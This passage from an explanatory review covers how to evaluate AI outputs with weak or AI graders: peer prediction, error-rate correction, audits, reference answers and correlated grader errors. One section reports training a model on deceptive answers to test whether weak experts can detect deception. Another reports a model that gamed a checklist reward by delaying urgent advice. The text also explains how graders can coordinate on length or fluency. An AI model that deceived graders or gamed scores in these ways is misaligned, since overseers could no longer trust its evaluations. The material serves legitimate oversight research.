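Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring against the outcome for people's best guesses and slightly worse for their full range of estimates. Both groups clearly beat the control group. But the top forecasters in the study were competing for prizes based on the outcomes, so the experiment shows that people forecast well when they try to match a panel that has a reason to be accurate. It doesn't show what happens when neither the forecasters nor the panel will ever be scored against the outcome.

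An earlier study by the same researchers came closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen expert forecasters estimated how many U.S. COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies would prevent, and earned bonuses for matching the other team's median. Nobody can observe the deaths that would have occurred under a policy the country didn't adopt. The teams worked separately, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83.

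This is encouraging evidence of reliability but weaker evidence of accuracy. The forecasters' median estimate of deaths in 2020 without any of these policies was about 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. Later research supported some of their rankings, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. The evidence was weaker for a stay-at-home order, the single policy they ranked best, although they had considered a stricter version than most real ones. In an anonymous survey afterward, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

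*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes using reciprocal scoring for forecasts of threats to humanity's survival. Feedback on these forecasts is slow at best, and if humanity died out, nobody would be left to pay the forecasters who had predicted it.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to the answers of language models. Two models answer the same question, and a third, called the *expert*, tries to predict the second model's answer with and without seeing the first model's. The first model earns

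score = log P(second answer, given the first) − log P(second answer)

If seeing the first answer makes the second four times as likely, the first model scores log 4, or about 1.4. The models then swap roles. The expert never has to decide which answer is right, so it can be much weaker than the models it scores.

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over those with low ones, using SmolLM, a model about one-sixtieth the size of Llama, as the expert. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the ratings of a conventional AI grader with 7 billion parameters.

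Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest answers from deliberately false but convincing ones. Conventional AI graders did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold, and it generally improved as the gap widened. They compare the expert to a juror. The less of the case a juror can work out alone, the more they have to rely on testimony, and the more it matters whether that testimony is honest.

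The results are less consistent than this account suggests. An expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest model higher on 72% to 80% of questions when the models had 3 to 7 billion parameters. But when Qwen 2.5 3B scored two copies of the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, the honest copy scored higher on only 44% of questions. The scores also tracked correctness less well than honesty. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, their correlation with whether an answer was right was −0.16, compared with 0.24 for a conventional grader of the same size, the highest in the comparison. Peer prediction therefore looks most useful when no strong, trustworthy grader is available.

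Results also varied by subject. The correlation between a domain's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is a drawback for evaluators who want to grade work without an answer key, since mathematics is often easier to check by other means.

The proof that honesty is rewarded covers only the case where one model starts to deceive while the others stay honest. When Qiu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter expert score four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the deceptive copies scored higher than the honest ones once two of the four were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

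Other researchers have tried to reduce what the method requires. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025), a model only has to judge whether two responses come from the same source, so an evaluator doesn't need access to the model's internal probabilities. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) replaces the other graders with repeated runs of one model, comparing runs on the same task with runs on new tasks. It warns that agreement between runs may not reflect information about the task, and that the result depends on the critic that decides which responses count as the same.

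### Coordinating on a cheap signal

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) makes the main objection to these schemes. Most of the theory assumes that graders can learn only one thing about an item, the judgment the designer wants. But a student grading an essay can see its length, formatting and grammar at a glance. Other graders will see the same features, so they can all coordinate on them without reading the essay.

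Under the many-task rule, graders can earn more by judging length than by judging quality. Suppose half of the outputs are good, half are long, and length is unrelated to quality. Two careful graders who err independently and are right 90% and 80% of the time agree on 74% of outputs. The rule subtracts the 50% agreement expected when their grades are compared across different outputs, so they earn 24 points. If both instead pass only the long outputs, they agree on 100%, and the same subtraction leaves them with 50 points for less work. An AI grader could use fluency in the same way.

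Gao and colleagues prove that, unless the designer knows in advance how honest reports are distributed, any rule based only on graders' reports has situations in which every grader does better by reporting a signal that takes little effort to get than by making the effort to be honest. The proof doesn't show that graders will always find and use that signal. In the experiments Gao and colleagues review, people reported truthfully in some studies and settled on uninformative answers in another.

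Gao and colleagues' alternative is to compare a random share of the grades with those of a trusted evaluator and pay a fixed amount for the rest. Suppose careful grading takes effort that a grader values at one point, and earns five points more than guessing when the grade is checked. Checking slightly more than 20% of the grades then makes careful work worthwhile, whatever the other graders do. They prove that, for the rules they examined, adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed to make honesty the most rewarding outcome for everyone. It can increase the number, because the checks then have to outweigh the benefit of following a group that has settled on the low-effort signal.

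This is a strong argument against using peer prediction where trusted checks are possible, as in a university course with teaching assistants. It is weaker for a forecast about the next century, because nobody can supply a trusted answer in time.

### Incentives for a model that is not trained on the score

All of these guarantees assume a grader that chooses its reports to raise its score. People may do this for money or reputation. A language model that never learns how its grades were scored has no such incentive.

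Training on the score can act as a kind of incentive because it makes high-scoring behavior more common, but it could also reinforce a shared preference for fluent answers if that scores well. A developer could also describe the scoring rule in the prompt and ask the model to maximize its score. Whether the theory applies then depends on how well the model can work out the best strategy and what it expects the other models to do.

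Without either, a peer prediction score only measures how well one model's answers predict another's. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that, by the theory alone, their evaluation should work only for models trained on the score. They therefore tested it on standard Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Larger models generally earned higher scores, and the overall correlation between scores and accuracy across domains was 0.50.

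This evidence is useful, but it covers only those models and questions, and the proofs about honest equilibria do not strengthen it. An evaluator who wants to use the score on models that weren't trained to maximize it needs to validate it on similar questions with known answers. Such models have no reason to coordinate, but the score can still reward agreement on an easy signal instead of the truth. If the models learned the same mistakes from similar data, their answers will predict one another anyway.

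## Fifth view: some grades must be checked against the truth

Yang and colleagues found that asking more graders that share a bias can't show whether a label is right. Supporters of the fifth view conclude that only outside evidence can reveal a systematic error. Such evidence could be an experiment's result, a forecast's outcome or an expert's check of an answer against its sources. Planted errors provide some of this evidence, but only about faults that someone thought to plant.

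Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show how badly grades can mislead without such evidence. Suppose an AI grader answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and passes any answer that matches its own. Systems X and Y are both right on the same 80 questions. Of the other 20, X gets 5 right and Y gets 15. On those 20, the grader fails every right answer and passes every wrong one. It passes 95 of X's answers and only 85 of Y's, although X is right 85% of the time and Y 95%. Rerunning the grader would give the same ranking. An expert who checked a few of the failed answers would find that they were all correct.

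High agreement with the truth doesn't rule out such reversals. If a grader agrees with the truth 85% of the time, its pass rate for a system can be up to 15 percentage points too high or too low. Without further assumptions, two systems' true pass rates must differ by more than 30 points before the grader is guaranteed to rank them correctly.

Checking every output would solve the problem, but labels from an expert such as an oncologist can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026). Evaluators therefore need to know how few checks are enough. Without any AI grades, an evaluator can check a random sample and count the good outputs. If 73% of a system's outputs are good, a sample of 100 gives a standard error of about 4.5 points, and halving that error takes 400 checks. The methods below use AI grades to get more information from each check. They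 treat the checks as correct, although experts make mistakes too.

### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

The simplest method adjusts a grader's pass rate for its error rates. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, which miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. A grader's passes include some good outputs and some bad ones, so

pass rate = true rate × true-positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

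where the true rate is the share of outputs that are good. Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (pass rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a grader passes 80% of a system's outputs. Earlier checks showed that it passes 95% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones. The true share of good outputs is then (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 73%.

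The correction divides by the gap between the grader's pass rates on good and bad outputs, so it magnifies small errors. With a gap of 0.55, an error of one percentage point in the overall pass rate moves the result by almost two points. If a grader passes 60% of good outputs and 50% of bad ones, the gap is only 0.10, and the same error moves the result by ten points.

The two error rates are also only estimates. If experts check 50 good outputs and 50 bad ones to measure them, the corrected rate has a standard error of about five points, no matter how many outputs the AI grader scores. It would be slightly more precise to have the experts check a random sample of 100 outputs and count the good ones. Correcting the rate this way saves work only if the evaluator measures the error rates once and reuses them for many systems.

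But the next system may make different mistakes. Suppose the grader also passes 80% of that system's outputs, but the bad ones are more convincing, so 60% of them pass. The system's true rate is (0.80 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60), or 57%. An evaluator who reused the old error rates would report 73%.

### When error rates change from one system to the next

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, study this problem for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A grader reads the record of an agent's steps, and it may judge long records less accurately than short ones. Its average error rates then depend on how many long records an agent produces, even if the grader doesn't know which agent it is grading. Reusing old error rates puts the corrected rate off by

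[true rate × change in true-positive rate + (1 − true rate) × change in false-positive rate] / (old true-positive rate − old false-positive rate)

In the example above, this is 0.43 × 0.20 / 0.55, or 16 points, which is the difference between 73% and 57%.

An error of this size can reverse a ranking. Suppose another system is good 65% of the time and the old error rates still hold for it, so its corrected rate is also 65%. It will rank below the system that scores 73% but is good only 57% of the time.

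There is some evidence that real graders' error rates vary this much. AgentRewardBench is a collection of AI agents' attempts at web tasks, labeled by experts. In an earlier analysis of these attempts, which Ameur and colleagues cite but did not repeat, three AI graders recognized 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. When the analysts corrected each agent's success rate using the graders' error rates on the other agents' attempts, the results ranged from 10 percentage points too high to 19 too low. Length may not be the cause, since long attempts can differ from short ones in other ways.

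Running the grader several times doesn't reliably help. If it passes a certain kind of bad output 60% of the time, the majority verdict of five independent runs will pass it 68% of the time.

An evaluator could instead measure the error rates separately for each kind of record, but this takes many labels. In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues sorted records into 48 kinds by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labels, only 21% of a new agent's records were of a kind with enough labels to measure both error rates, and the corrected success rate was off by 19 points on average. With 4,800 labels, it was still off by eight points.

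They recommend a random audit of the new agent's own records. The evaluator sets each record's chance of being checked in advance, and every chance must be above zero. Suppose an agent produces 800 short records and 200 long ones, and the grader passes 700 of the 1,000. If the evaluator gives each short record a 10% chance and each long one a 50% chance, each checked short record stands for ten short records and each checked long one for two long ones.

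| | Records checked | Bad ones the grader passed | Good ones the grader failed | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 8 | 2 | −6 × 10 = −60 |
| Long | 100 | 5 | 25 | +20 × 2 = +40 |

The estimated number of successes is 700 − 60 + 40 = 680, or 68%. This method is right on average whatever mistakes the grader makes, because the evaluator sets each record's chance of being audited. In the simulation with 48 kinds of record, auditing a random 12% of the new agent's records reduced the average error to about two points. Ameur and colleagues don't report how many records were audited, so the result doesn't show which approach needs fewer labels. In another simulation, with four agents, reusing old error rates never produced the correct ranking in 250 attempts, while the audited estimates had almost no bias.

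People often check the results during an audit and stop when they look clear, which makes ordinary statistics unreliable. In 200 simulated audits, researchers recalculated a standard 95% confidence interval after every record, and it contained the true rate at every point in only 54% of the audits. A *confidence sequence*, a wider interval that stays valid however often someone checks it, contained the true rate at every point in 99.5%.

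If nobody can audit the new agent, Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a range. In one of their examples, the earlier labels don't cover the kind of record that makes up 20% of an agent's total. Successes among the other records make up 44.5% of the total. The agent's success rate could be anywhere from 44.5%, if every uncovered record is a failure, to 64.5%, if every one is a success. The true rate in the example is 52.5%. Assuming that the error rates for short records apply to all records gives 43.1%, which is below the range. When comparing agents by their ranges, an evaluator should rank one above another only if its whole range is above the other's.

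### Combining a few checks with many grades

When every output has the same chance of a check, the audit works in much the same way as *prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Count a pass or a good output as 1, and a fail or a bad output as 0. The estimate of the true rate is

average grade on the unchecked outputs + average of (truth − grade) on the checked outputs

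The second term measures the grader's bias on this particular system and removes it.

Suppose the grader passes 80% of 10,000 outputs, and experts check 200 others. The experts find that 150 of the 200 are good, while the grader passed 164. The checked outputs alone give an estimate of 75% good. The grader's pass rate on them is 82%, which is seven points too high, so prediction-powered inference gives 80 − 7 = 73%. This estimate is lower because the grader passed a smaller share of the 10,000 outputs than of the sample. That suggests the sample happened to include slightly too many good outputs, and the method adjusts for it.

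The estimate is unbiased even if the grader is poor, but a poor grader can make it less precise than a simple count because the differences between truth and grade vary so much. A refined version takes a weighted average of the two estimates and relies more on the grades when they correlate strongly with the truth. With the best weight, this average is never less precise than the simple count.

### Why grades can save at most half of the checks

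Dorner and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, asked how much any method of this kind can save. The answer depends on ρ, the correlation between the grades and the truth. They prove that even with unlimited grades, no unbiased method can make n checks worth more than

n / (1 − ρ²)

For the grader that passes 95% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones, ρ² is 0.375 when 73% of the outputs are good. Checking 200 outputs with this grader is at most as informative as checking 320 without a grader.

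Their main result is about graders that are no more accurate than the system they grade, which is common when a new system is better than any model available to grade it. In that case, ρ² can't exceed one half, so using the grades can at most halve the number of expert checks an evaluator needs, for example from 1,000 to 500.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for a system that is right 90% of the time. In simplified form, it goes like this:

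1. Before anyone sees a grade, the variance of an output's true score is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09.
2. A person who sees the grade and guesses whether the output is good will be wrong at least 10% of the time. Following the grade leads to at least 10% errors, since the grader is no more accurate than the system. Ignoring it and always guessing "good" leads to exactly 10%.
3. If an output with a given grade has a chance r of being good, the remaining variance is r × (1 − r). The best guess is wrong with a probability equal to the smaller of r and 1 − r. The larger one is at least one half, so the remaining variance is at least half of the error rate, or 0.05.
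4. The number of checks needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance. The grades can therefore reduce it to 0.05 / 0.09, or 56% of the original number, but no further.

If a system is right a fraction b of the time, the same steps give a minimum of 1 / (2b), which approaches one half as b approaches 1.

The theorem assumes that scores are pass or fail, the method is unbiased, and the evaluator picks the outputs to check uniformly at random. It also assumes that the grader agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference when the grader gives probabilities instead of verdicts. If the grader makes half as many errors as the system, the limit rises from two to four.

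Their experiments suggest that the practical gains are often smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, pass-or-fail grades more than doubled the value of a check only when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the grader, the gain stayed below a factor of two for all six models. These models are old, but the theorem applies to any grader that meets its conditions, including crowd workers who are less accurate than the system they assess.

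### Giving up some certainty to save checks

Some researchers accept a small bias in exchange for more precision. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a system's failure rate and the grader's two error rates together. They restrict the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the checked outputs, which prevents extreme estimates when few outputs have been checked. Their method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that also grouped outputs by the grader's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when few outputs had been checked.

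Another option is to choose more carefully which outputs people label. Unell and colleagues did this to estimate how well a grader's scores correlate with people's. Their method draws 20 random sets of outputs and measures how well the grader's scores correlate with other AI models' scores, both in each set and across all the outputs. People then label the set whose correlation is closest to the overall one. Compared with labeling a random set, this reduced the average error by 18.7% and the number of labels needed by 32.5%. The method works only if a set that is typical of how the grader correlates with other models is also typical of how it correlates with people.

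*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) combines the scores of many AI graders to learn which prompts demand similar skills and which models have those skills. The method then uses a small set of human labels to align the results with people's judgments. With as little as 10% of the human labels, it recovered the ranking of models within each category of prompt. It also predicted the average scores of new models without any human labels for those models. These predictions need more caution, since a new model may fail in ways that the AI graders miss.

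### Giving the grader a correct answer

The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply when judging an output is much easier than producing it. One way to make judging easier is to give the grader a correct answer to compare with. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions about business and finance, with detailed answers. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and had six AI models answer all 200. Three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect, and the researchers set aside the 14% without a clear verdict.

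Five of the models then served as graders. In one test, they had to pick the correct answer from a pair. The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts, measured by kappa.

| Reference answer | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions GPT-4o couldn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o graded well mainly on questions it could answer itself. Writing its own reference first made it worse on the others, because it then compared the answers with a wrong one. Using an expert's answer as the reference fixed most of the problem. With an expert's reference, even Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, graded better than GPT-4o did without one.

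However, the reference has to be right. Krumdick and colleagues introduced mistakes into some of the experts' answers. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five graders' average kappa was 0.69 when they were given the experts' original answers, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the faulty answers. They often rejected correct answers that didn't match the faulty reference. Faulty references also occur in practice. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers that came with the 40 MT-Bench questions, and 15 of those answers were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

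Experts needed about an hour to create, clean and verify each finance question and its answer, but they may only need to check an answer that an AI model has written. Graders reached a kappa of 0.61 when their references were GPT-4o answers that people had verified as correct, not far below the 0.69 they reached with the experts' own answers. Graders can also reuse a verified reference for every system that answers the same question. Verifying references is therefore one of the most efficient ways to use expert time, but only for questions with a known correct answer.

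### Outcomes that arrive only for approved work

When a grader decides which proposals get funding, we usually learn the truth only about the ones it approves. Suppose it assesses 100 research proposals, 40 of which are good.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader approves | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Grader rejects | 8 | 42 | 50 |

The funder pays for the 50 approved projects and later learns that 32 of them worked, a success rate of 64%. It never learns that the grader rejected eight good proposals. The grader's true-positive rate is 80%, but the funder can't calculate it. As far as the funder knows, anywhere from none to all 50 of the rejected proposals were good, so the true-positive rate could be anywhere from 39% to 100%, and the false-positive rate anywhere from 26% to 100%.

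Waiting for more outcomes doesn't help if they all come from approved projects. Retraining the grader on those outcomes could make things worse. The developer would see every bad proposal that the grader approved but no good one that it rejected, so the feedback would mostly make the grader stricter.

To find the missed proposals, the funder has to try some of the rejected ones. Suppose it picks ten of the 50 at random. On average, 1.6 of them will be good. Since each one represents five rejected proposals, this gives an estimate of eight missed proposals, which is correct. But a single sample of ten may be misleading, because it has a 14% chance of containing no good proposals. With a sample of 25, that chance falls to 0.2%.

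Funding 25 rejected proposals is expensive, because 21 of them will probably fail. The funder can reduce the cost by giving proposals just below the cut-off a higher chance of funding than those at the bottom, as long as it records the chances and weights the results accordingly. It could also ask experts to review a random sample of rejected proposals, which is cheaper but gives a prediction instead of the actual outcome.

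Clinicians can review medical advice that a grader has flagged as dangerous, even though nobody should give it to patients to see what happens. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audits of a grader in live use include outputs it rejects as well as those it accepts, and that reviewers not know the grader's verdict. The paper cites a study of mammograms in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

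### When grades change the system

Developers also use grades to improve systems, either by keeping the version with the highest score or by training a model on the scores. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that the grader then becomes part of the medical intervention it was supposed to measure. In their example, an AI scribe drafts a doctor's notes from a patient's visit and leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The grader gives the notes a passing score because its instructions don't mention follow-up advice. If the developers keep choosing the version that scores best, the omission may persist or become more common.

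Selecting by score can also invalidate the grader's measured error rates. Take the system that is good 73% of the time and has a pass rate of 80%. Suppose its developers try a new version that is also good 73% of the time, but 60% of its bad outputs pass instead of 40%. Its pass rate is 85%, so they will prefer it. If they apply the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates, they will conclude that 83% of its outputs are good. The more versions they try, the more likely they are to find one whose bad outputs pass more often.

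Abou Mrad and colleagues describe two studies in which higher grades came with worse answers. In one, a model trained on the total score from a checklist learned to delay the most important instruction, such as calling emergency services, and regained the lost points by adding advice. On physician-written criteria that weren't used in training, its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's. In the other, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one AI grader and by 13.1 according to a grader from another model family. It also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. The evidence is still limited, and the first study didn't measure harm to patients.

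They conclude that the grader that guided a change shouldn't supply the only evidence that the change worked. A developer should compare the new version with the one it would replace, on cases not used in development. Assessors should be independent of the team that chose the new version, and they shouldn't know which system produced each output or how the grader scored it. For changes that are risky, widespread and hard to reverse, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend a prospective study in the setting where clinicians will use the system. They also warn that test cases stop being independent once developers use the results to revise the system.

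## Do graders make the same mistakes as the systems they grade?

Developers often choose a grader from a different company than the system it checks, hoping that the two will make different mistakes. If they do, the grader's approval is strong evidence that an output is right. The more their mistakes overlap, the weaker that evidence becomes, because the grader will approve more of the system's wrong outputs.

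Gorbett and colleagues give an exact formula for the overlap. Suppose two graders judge the same set of false claims. The first wrongly accepts a share p1 of them, the second accepts a share p2, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The rate of false agreement, or the share of false claims that both accept, is

false agreement = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1 × (1 − p1)) × √(p2 × (1 − p2))

The first term is the overlap we would expect if the graders erred independently. The second is the extra overlap from errors that tend to fall on the same claims.

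If one grader accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent. If the first grader accepts every false claim that the second does, both accept 5% of false claims. The correlation between their errors is then only 0.69, because it can't reach 1 when the error rates differ. Two pairs of graders with the same individual error rates can therefore differ tenfold in how often both graders are wrong together.

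Suppose these graders judge 1,000 true and 1,000 false claims, and both accept all the true ones. If their errors are independent, 5 of the 1,005 claims they both accept are false. If their errors are fully shared, 50 of 1,050 are false, as many as if the second grader had worked alone. The formula also applies to a grader and the system it checks, if we treat the system's answer to a yes-or-no question as accepting or rejecting a claim.

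### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest measurement of shared errors. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. Two models that are both right must agree, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in each pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

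On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average when both were wrong. Random choice would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. But random choice is a weak baseline, because question writers include wrong options meant to be tempting, and two people who misread a question might choose the same one.

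Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but so did accurate models from different developers. On HELM, two models agreed about two percentage points more often if they shared a developer. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models did. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer had the larger effect, about seven points compared with about five for accuracy.

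Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one supplying the key, especially those from the same developer, and lowered the scores of more accurate models.

Suppose the grading model is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker system is right on 60. They are both wrong on 16 questions, and on 10 of those they give the same wrong answer, which the grader passes. The grader also fails the system's correct answers on the 4 questions that only the system gets right. The system's score is therefore 60 + 10 − 4 = 66, six points too high. A system that shared fewer wrong answers with the grader would gain less.

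A real grader reads an answer before judging it and might recognize a mistake it would have made itself. The experiment uses a model's own answers as the answer key, which rules this out, so it may overstate how often graders miss such mistakes.

### Similarity between a grader and a system

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested models that graded written answers. They first needed a measure of similarity that didn't simply reflect accuracy, since two accurate models will agree often just because they are both right. Their measure, CAPA, has the same form as kappa but defines chance agreement differently. For questions with n options and models with accuracies a1 and a2, chance agreement is

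a1 × a2 + (1 − a1) × (1 − a2) / (n − 1)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree if they had these accuracies, erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. In the example above, with four options, it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 / 3, or about 51%. The grader and the system give the same answer 66% of the time, so their similarity is (0.66 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.31. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options count as similar.

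In one study, 39 models answered 8,707 hard questions, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. Nine models then marked the written answers as right or wrong without a reference answer. All nine gave higher marks to models whose multiple-choice answers were more like their own, even after controlling for the accuracy of the model being graded. The remaining correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen 2.5 7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, which was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

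Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors. If this trend continues, AI graders will share more errors with the systems they check as those errors become harder for people to find. Errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

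### Wrong answer keys can look like shared errors

Errors in a benchmark's answer key could also explain why models appear to make the same mistakes, since two models that both give the right answer would both be marked wrong.

This happens often enough to matter. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that correcting the labels on a group of popular benchmarks reduced model errors on most of them, often by more than half. On SVAMP, a set of math word problems, about 75% of the apparent errors were on poorly written or mislabeled questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that later benchmarks inherited mistakes from the answer key of MMLU-Pro, one of the two question sets behind the trend that Goel and colleagues found.

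Errors in the answer key could also produce such a trend alone. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's four-option questions have a wrong key, and two models err independently and choose among the wrong options at random. The table shows how often they would appear to choose the same wrong answer on questions where neither model's answer matches the key.

| True accuracy of both models | Apparent agreement when both are "wrong" |
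|---|---|
| 60% | 37% |
| 85% | 65% |
| 95% | 91% |

The correct figure is 33% in every row. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so faulty questions account for a growing share of the remaining errors.

This doesn't show that wrong answer keys caused the published trends, and there is evidence that models do share real errors. Gorbett and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.28 between models' errors on a set of simple factual statements whose labels are almost free of mistakes. But for highly accurate models, a measurement of shared error is reliable only if the answer key is.

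### Nine graders and about two votes

Kohli measured how much the graders in a panel overlap. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority's label as the truth.

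The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.391. The effective number of graders is the number of independent graders whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. For k graders with an average correlation of ρ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

For this panel, the effective number of graders is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more graders of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number approaches 1/ρ as k grows, which is about 2.6 here. Five graders would already have given about 2.0.

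Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, explains that the gains run out because averaging cancels the errors particular to each grader but leaves those that all of them share. In his example, 12 evaluators have biases with a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores reduces random noise to 0.29 times that of a single evaluator, but it reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 evaluators with independent biases would.

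The nine graders in Kohli's panel often made mistakes on the same pairs. They all agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of those, so a unanimous verdict was wrong about once in 11 cases. If they had erred independently, it would have been wrong about once in 5,000. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected from independent errors. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

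The graders might make the same mistakes because some pairs are hard. To test this, Kohli sorted the pairs into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed and measured each grader's error rates in each group. He then simulated graders who erred independently at those rates. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more often than the real one. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of that gap to shared difficulty, or 13.5% when he used ten groups instead of three. But he measured difficulty for people, and a pair that nearly everyone finds easy could still mislead every model, so the result doesn't show why the models err together.

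People seem to share fewer mistakes than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones across the three datasets, while labels from the nine models are worth 2.2 to 2.5. But the comparison favors people because their own majority defines the truth. If most people misread a sentence, their answer counts as correct, and the models that read it correctly are all marked wrong, which makes the models' errors look more alike.

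Running one grader several times is usually worse than using different graders. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that errors in repeated votes correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen 3 models they tested and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent.

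### What pairwise correlations leave out

The effective number of graders summarizes a panel well if the user averages the graders' scores. It is less informative about how often all the graders are wrong on the same item, because it depends only on the correlations between pairs. Suppose three graders are each wrong on 10 of 100 items, and any two of them are both wrong on 4. The correlation between any two graders' errors is then 0.33. Both panels below fit this description.

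| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Items all three get wrong | 4 | 0 |
| Items exactly two get wrong | 0 | 12 |
| Items only one gets wrong | 18 | 6 |
| Wrong majority verdicts | 4 | 12 |

Unanimous approval is much safer with Panel B, and a majority vote is safer with Panel A. No pairwise measure can tell them apart.

Chen (2026) proves this in general in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and measures how much it matters. In the study, 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, attempted competition mathematics problems. A standard statistical model fitted to every pair's correlation predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3% of the problems, but they all failed on 5.2% (17 of 330). With so few shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A wrong answer key could explain why all 67 models missed a problem. The study also tested problem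 solving, and grading someone else's solution may produce different errors.

### Does it help to use a different model family?

Kohli found that pairs of graders from the same developer had slightly more correlated errors than pairs from different developers, by 0.047 on average. But the three most correlated pairs all came from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Picking a grader from another company therefore doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

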